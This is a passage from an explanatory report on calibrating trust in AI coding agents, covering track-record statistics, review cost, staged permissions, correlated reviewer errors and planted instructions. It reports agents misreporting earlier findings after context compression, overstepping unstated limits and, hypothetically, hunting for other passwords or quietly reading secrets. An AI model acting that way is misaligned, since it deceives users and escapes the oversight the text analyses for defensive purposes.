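Pheo's gate keeps a separate count for each type of action on each resource, and resets the count to zero when a person rejects an action. Because an agent can start over any number of times, this rule will eventually promote any agent that sometimes succeeds. By Taneja and Weber's figures, an agent that fails 5% of the time would reach 59 clean runs in a row after 392 approvals on average. An agent that fails 10% of the time would get there after about 5,000 actions. The 95% confidence applies only to a set of runs whose size the team chose in advance.

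It is better to fix the number of runs in advance and count the failures. With one failure in *n* runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. A team that planned 475 runs and saw one failure can therefore also claim a rate "below 1%".

### How the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* limit assumes that future runs resemble past ones, that someone would have noticed a failure, and that the runs are independent.

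A model update can make the first assumption false, and so can a change in the work. A record of three hundred clean library upgrades doesn't show how an agent will handle database changes. A gradual change is harder to notice. As people come to trust an agent, they may give it harder tasks, which Anthropic suggests is one reason the longest runs grew. Most of the tasks in the record are then easier than the ones ahead. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a clean record on tests for dangerous capabilities can't establish that the test conditions match those in deployment.

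If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). If they notice half, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs is 2%. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a team's checks caught the same share of failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs would be 7.4%.

Runs of the same agent are rarely independent. Tang and colleagues found, for example, that breakdowns tend to cluster within projects. In the extreme case, where an agent repeats ten tasks 30 times each and always gets the same result on the same task, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit returns to 25.9%.

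Taneja and Weber also object that the record comes from supervised work, while promotion removes the supervisor. If the reviewer was filtering out bad actions, a clean record may be evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's. The problem is worst when a team leaves rejected actions out of the record. Counting each rejection as a failure partly fixes this, but it misses the times a supervisor corrects a misunderstanding before it leads to a bad action.

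### When review is worth its cost

A failure rate is useful only in combination with the cost of a failure. The earlier rule for when review pays for itself applies here too. A person should review an action when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *d* is the chance that review catches a failure, which was written earlier as 1 − *m*. As before, *p* is the failure rate, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of a review. In both examples below, a review again takes ten minutes and catches 80% of failures.

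| | Reversible edit | Production database change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a failure | 30 minutes | 100 hours |
| Review pays if the failure rate exceeds | 42% | 0.21%, or one in 480 |
| Clean runs needed before review can stop | 6 | About 1,440 |

The last row shows how many clean runs it takes to bring the 95% upper limit below the break-even rate. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for the edit, so its figure of six comes from the exact formula. A developer can collect six clean edits in a morning. At five database changes a week, collecting 1,440 clean ones would take more than five years, and the team would have replaced the model many times by then.

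The upper limit is a cautious choice for *p*. A team that used the average estimate instead, 1/(*n* + 2), would stop reviewing after about 480 clean changes. That would still take almost two years, so a track record alone will rarely justify unreviewed changes to a production database.

Even a weak check can be worthwhile if it is quick. Suppose a glance at a command takes ten seconds and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If each dangerous command that runs would lose 100 hours of work, the check saves more time on average than it takes when more than one command in about 4,900 is dangerous. However, adding prompts can lower *d* through approval fatigue, making each prompt less useful.

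Few teams know their own *d*. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on agents in businesses, uses a score to decide which cases an agent handles alone and which go to a person. It calculates a statistical lower limit for the agent's success rate on its own cases, but assumes a success rate for the human reviewers. A team can measure *d* by planting faults, much as it would test a monitor.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 hours as equal to the certain loss of one hour. That is reasonable for losses a team can absorb. For a loss that could close the business, expected loss is the wrong measure, and some actions should always need approval. Pheo's gate requires approval for 13 of its 33 types of action, including deployments, destructive commands and access to credentials, no matter how many clean runs the agent has had.

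### What can supplement a track record

Making a mistake reversible is often faster than collecting evidence that it won't happen. If the team in the database example can restore a backup in two hours, the loss falls from 100 hours to two, and the break-even failure rate rises from one in 480 to about one in ten. The team then needs about 30 clean runs instead of 1,440. Some of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed accepted plans they didn't fully understand because they could reverse the result later. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, reversibility came up least often of the four conditions for more autonomy.

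Restoring a backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. Irreversible actions like these may be rare enough for a person to check every one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible. Claude judged each tool call separately, so it may have missed actions whose effects became permanent only in combination.

Independent tests lower the failure rate of the changes that get through. If 2% of an agent's changes are faulty and a test suite catches 90% of those, 0.2% of the changes will be faulty and still pass. Supporting a 0.2% failure rate with a track record alone would take about 1,500 clean runs, compared with 150 for a 2% rate. The tests have to be based on something other than the agent's own reading of the task, because an agent that misunderstood the request may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

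A team can expand an agent's permissions in stages, using each stage to gather evidence for the next while mistakes still do little harm. It might use the stages below, applying them separately to each kind of work.

| The agent may do alone | A person still | Evidence for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and propose edits | Approves each edit | A handful of acceptable edits |
| Edit and test on a separate branch | Reviews every change before merging | Dozens of sound changes that passed independent tests |
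| Merge changes of that kind | Reads a random sample and anything unusual | Hundreds of changes with few failures, and a rollback that someone has tried |
| Deploy to a test copy of the system | Approves each release to users | For high-stakes systems, possibly none |

The random sample lets the team keep adding to the record after routine review stops. Without it, the team would learn only about failures big enough to cause complaints.

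### Software its operator could not have written

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to rely almost entirely on these supplements. She had no formal training in software but used coding agents to build a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have written the code herself, and she couldn't realistically check it by reading it line by line.

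She approved each plan before the agent started. The finished change had to pass the project's tests, and a second agent that hadn't seen the development conversation reviewed it. She then tried the change on a private test copy and decided whether to release it. File permissions and the system's design kept production data out of the agents' reach throughout.

She also tested the tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. When a test was meant to detect a certain failure, she had that failure recreated to see whether the test caught it. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items.

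This worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. It worked less well for hidden properties:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned results. If ten of 100 checks don't run and 88 of the others pass, such a report shows 97.8%, although only 88% of the checks have passed.
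- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison, and doesn't establish that the software is secure or complies with health-privacy law. The reviewing agents also used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same mistakes. But the study shows that a person can control what reaches production without being able to read the code, and that the automatic checks need to be verified too.

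For each check, Ferris and Bonilla suggest finding out whether it observes the intended outcome or a substitute, whether it really ran, whether missing results stay visible, and how much it can do without approval. In the database example, the case for less review depends on recovery taking two hours. Before relying on that figure, the team should restore a recent backup to a spare machine, confirm that the data are usable, and time how long it takes.

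## How trusting an agent differs from trusting a human colleague

The operator of the healthcare platform could rely on her agents without deciding whether they meant well, a judgement that is a large part of trusting a human colleague.

### Trust and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In their account, people base this willingness on three judgements about the other person:

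- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. A good analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, as a mentor does, and not just for profit.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. People judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words.

Ability means nearly the same thing for a coding agent as for a human colleague, and a team can estimate it from tests and past outcomes. Part of integrity applies too, because a developer can compare an agent's report with its log. Establishing that an agent has principles is harder. Mayer and colleagues warn against inferring trustworthiness from predictability, because outside controls may produce it. For example, if an agent never damaged the live database because it had no password, a team can't tell from that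 record what the agent would do with one.

Benevolence is the hardest to apply to an agent. Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means depending on their good will, while mere reliance can rest on their habits. Kant's neighbours relied on his routine to tell the time. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

Baier also describes trust as leaving something valuable in another's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means well. His mistake is very close to an agent's overeager action. Baier adds that people can normally pick up cues about what others have entrusted to them. Agents often miss these cues. In the test of vague requests described earlier, most of the out-of-scope actions broke a limit that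 nobody had stated. A developer therefore has to write down limits that colleagues might not need to have spelled out.

Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires good will. *Trust*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, reports the objection that we trust strangers without assuming they have good will towards us. On "risk-assessment" views, we trust someone whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives, so a coding agent could be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She thinks whatever we trust must have a will, but she counts firms as having one, so a developer could at least trust the company behind the coding agent.

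This dispute makes little difference to how often a developer should check an agent's work, because trust requires evidence of competence on every view. It matters more in situations nobody planned for, where people count on a colleague's good will but an agent needs an enforced limit or an instruction to stop and ask.

### Willison's comparison with another team

Simon Willison, a software developer, no longer reads every line that coding agents write, even for production software. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he compares this to using another team's image-resizing service. A developer would read the documentation, start using the service, and look at its code only if something went wrong.

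Willison is still uncomfortable, because the other team has a professional reputation to protect and Claude Code doesn't. There is also a risk of "normalization of deviance", in which each time unreviewed code works, it becomes easier to skip the next review, even one that would have caught a problem.

A reputation informs people about past work and gives its owner a reason to be careful. Published tests and other users' experience provide similar information about agents. Agents lack the personal incentive to be careful, though the companies that make them have a commercial one.

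A bigger weakness of the comparison is that many teams may already have used the same image service, whereas an agent writes new code for each request. Willison partly recognises this. An agent can now produce a project with a hundred commits, a polished introduction and thorough tests in half an hour, so he gives more weight to whether somebody has used the software for a couple of weeks.

### Teammate or tool

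*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) argues for designing agents as teammates. Software work involves requirements, past decisions and maintenance as well as writing code, and an agent that reads a bug report, edits several files and proposes a change is already taking part in that work. To do it well, the agent needs the project's history and has to explain its choices in engineering terms. People must also be able to interrupt it.

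Aleti and colleagues would count an agent as a software engineer only if it can handle work beyond coding, plan and use tools, collaborate with people, respect human values, and justify its decisions. They intend this as a higher standard than writing code autonomously.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to this kind of language. People tend to treat AI as human, which Ryan considers especially problematic when they apply moral activities such as trust to it. For example, a European Commission expert group holds that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI.

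The two sides differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Melo recommends logs, recorded reasons and human checkpoints, not unrestricted autonomy. Thinking of the agent as a teammate helps in deciding what information to give it, because a new colleague would need much of the same background. The tool view is a better guide to who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. But unlike an ordinary tool such as a compiler, an agent can respond to a failed login by looking for another password.

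### Accountability

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The documents generally gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for checking it. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid, whichever was greater. Replit and Cursor required users to cover some of the companies' losses from legal claims. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over output, unless they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

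The person who runs an agent therefore usually bears the consequences of its mistakes. A team should decide beforehand who is responsible for each kind of change, and a company should check its contract before letting staff turn off safety features.

Putting a person's name on a change isn't enough. Melo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had no real means of preventing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a developer who approves a change because of an AI reviewer's confident but wrong security report. When the change leads to a breach, it is hard to determine who is liable. The paper proposes letting only people merge changes, but this helps only if they have the time and information to refuse.

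Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's actions may never appear in a code change. An agent could read a secret key and then submit a harmless patch. Besides reviewing the code, the accountable person therefore needs the action log and the power to stop the agent.

### Uneven skill

When a colleague succeeds at a hard task, you can usually infer something about how well they would do easier, related ones. An agent's skills are less predictable. One agent described earlier wrote a patch by hand but miscounted its lines, a mistake that few people who could write the patch would make.

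Agents can also have different blind spots from people. *PROBE* (2026) reports that leading coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. This is a reason to use both agent and human review rather than replace one with the other.

### Memory that depends on summaries

When the harness compresses a long session, an agent may forget a design choice it made a few hours earlier, which a human colleague would normally remember.

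*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines one real case in which a user wanted text copied from a terminal to come out without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. After the harness compressed the session, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

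The researchers froze the session just before the compression and restarted it many times, changing how the history was compressed.

| What the agent had after the restart | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| A fuller record, with the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word | 24 of 35 |
| A shorter digest | 12 of 35 |
| The default summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |

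With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of the fuller record.

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the default summariser didn't receive. In the Qwen runs, 26 of the 35 summaries contained the false claim that the chosen approach was impossible. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier". However, there was no clear link between what a Qwen run's summary said about the approach and whether that run kept the plan, so losing the history may have mattered more than the false claim.

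The percentages may not apply to other sessions, since Woolford and Suzuki chose this case because compression had gone wrong, and they designed the method that did best. Some of the runs that dropped the plan still produced reasonable designs. But the 15 uncompressed runs are good evidence that compression caused the change of direction.

It makes sense to have the agent record important decisions and their reasons in a project file during a long session. After compression, a developer should check any claim about earlier findings against the log. Woolford and Suzuki also cite research in which prohibitions faded faster than requirements and false approvals in summaries led to unauthorised actions. These findings are another reason to enforce important bans.

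### Sudden changes

Mayer and colleagues expect evidence of benevolence to build up as two people work together. A model update interrupts this by changing the product's behaviour for every user at once under the same name. A hosted model may also vary without an announced update, so Woolford and Suzuki alternated between the two methods in their GPT-6.1 Terra runs.

A team should record the model version with each session, stay on a fixed version where the provider allows it, and rerun a saved set of tasks before giving an updated agent its old permissions. The sandbox and independent tests remain useful after an update, but the clean runs behind a 3/*n* limit are mostly evidence about the old model.

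### Volume and speed

Willison asks what else breaks when a developer goes from producing 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. Code review is an obvious candidate, because a careful reviewer who reads 250 lines an hour would need eight hours to check a day's output instead of 48 minutes.

Aleti and colleagues suggest that developers inspect evidence about the work instead of all the code. The evidence would include whether the output meets the requirements, what the agent assumed and where it was uncertain. They also suggest treating deployed code as provisional and monitoring how it behaves. This approach is probably unavoidable with so much code, but the agent shouldn't be the only one choosing the evidence, because the developer would then be trusting the agent's own report of its work.

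### Planted instructions

A colleague who gets a strange request in a manager's name can phone the manager to check, but a model may have only the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models weigh information differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing verifies that source. Models are also more likely to accept an error from outside when it matches an answer they already found plausible, so tests that plant arbitrary wrong answers can miss the most dangerous cases.

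People fall for fake messages too, but the same planted text may work on many copies of an agent. How far to trust an agent depends on what it has read during the session. Even an agent that is reliable on a team's own code should have fewer permissions, and preferably no passwords, while it works with unknown web pages or files.

### Complete records and repeated attempts

Agents are also easier to monitor than colleagues. A harness can record every tool call, whereas few people would accept having every keystroke examined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain point, monitoring someone more means trusting them less. Monitoring an agent doesn't damage a relationship in this way, so a team can keep detailed logs even of agents that rarely fail.

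A team can also restart an agent from the same state many times, which is impossible with a colleague, who would remember the first attempt. After an agent made a poor decision, Woolford and Suzuki reran it 35 times with one detail changed, so they could test what had caused the decision instead of asking the agent to explain it. Replays can also show whether an old guardrail still has any effect. A replay is a fair test only if it restores the files, the date and any outside services the agent used, and even then a hosted model may have changed.

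### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Teams often have one agent review another's code, as they would with human colleagues. The review helps less if both agents tend to miss the same faults.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability *p*. Give each reviewer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the correlation between the scores is ρ, their covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The covariance is also the chance that both miss, minus *p*². Therefore

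P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The table uses reviewers who each miss 10% of faults.

| Correlation ρ | Faults both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Adding reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent judgements *n* correlated ones are worth, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.5, ten reviewers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. The formula applies to the average of the reviewers' scores, and *SCAFFOLD* warns against using it directly when ρ is unknown.

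*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives reasons to expect a high correlation. Models from one family share much of their training, and a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies.

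This percentage excludes questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not ρ. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

A newer test suggests the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors explain only part of that gap, because the vote also included weaker models.

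The closest evidence for programming comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language to write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

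Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) for pairs from the same agent. Using a different agent therefore reduced shared failures only slightly.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. But much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. In 31.5% of the groups, the vote failed on at least one input.

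Human programmers share mistakes too. The experiment repeats one from 1986, in which 27 people wrote the program separately and their failures were also strongly correlated. A team can't assume that two colleagues' mistakes are independent either. But agents are much cheaper to add, so it is tempting to count their votes as separate evidence.

Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than changing the model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a system that approved a proposal only if two checks agreed. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that were approved.

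| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The independent source helped most when the shared one was out of date. When all sources were degraded, two different models with separate sources still approved 41.4%. For code review, independent evidence could be the customer's original request or tests written before the agent started.

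A team can estimate ρ, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, by planting faults. If each reviewer misses 20 of 200 and both miss the same 11, then they both miss 5.5% of the faults and ρ is 0.5. Misses on real faults may be more or less correlated than misses on planted ones. The team can't estimate ρ by comparing the reviewers' opinions without known answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains that such a comparison can reveal how the reviewers' biases differ but not the bias they share.

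### Which habits carry over

Several habits of trust between colleagues work well with agents. People give a new colleague small jobs first, and trust them with one kind of work before another. They write handover notes, which are even more useful to an agent that may lose its history. They ask "How do you know?", and an agent can answer by pointing to a test result or a line in the log. This is more useful than asking "Are you sure?", which may only get another assurance.

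Getting a second opinion also works with agents, as it does with human colleagues, provided the second reviewer has something independent to check against. A person and an agent may be a better pair than two agents. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone.

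Polished work is weaker evidence of effort when it comes from an agent than from a colleague, and an apology is weaker evidence that the mistake won't happen again. A colleague who has apologised for deleting a file will probably remember it next week, but an agent may start its next session with no record of the incident. Preventing a repeat may then depend on somebody adding a rule or removing the agent's permission to delete files.
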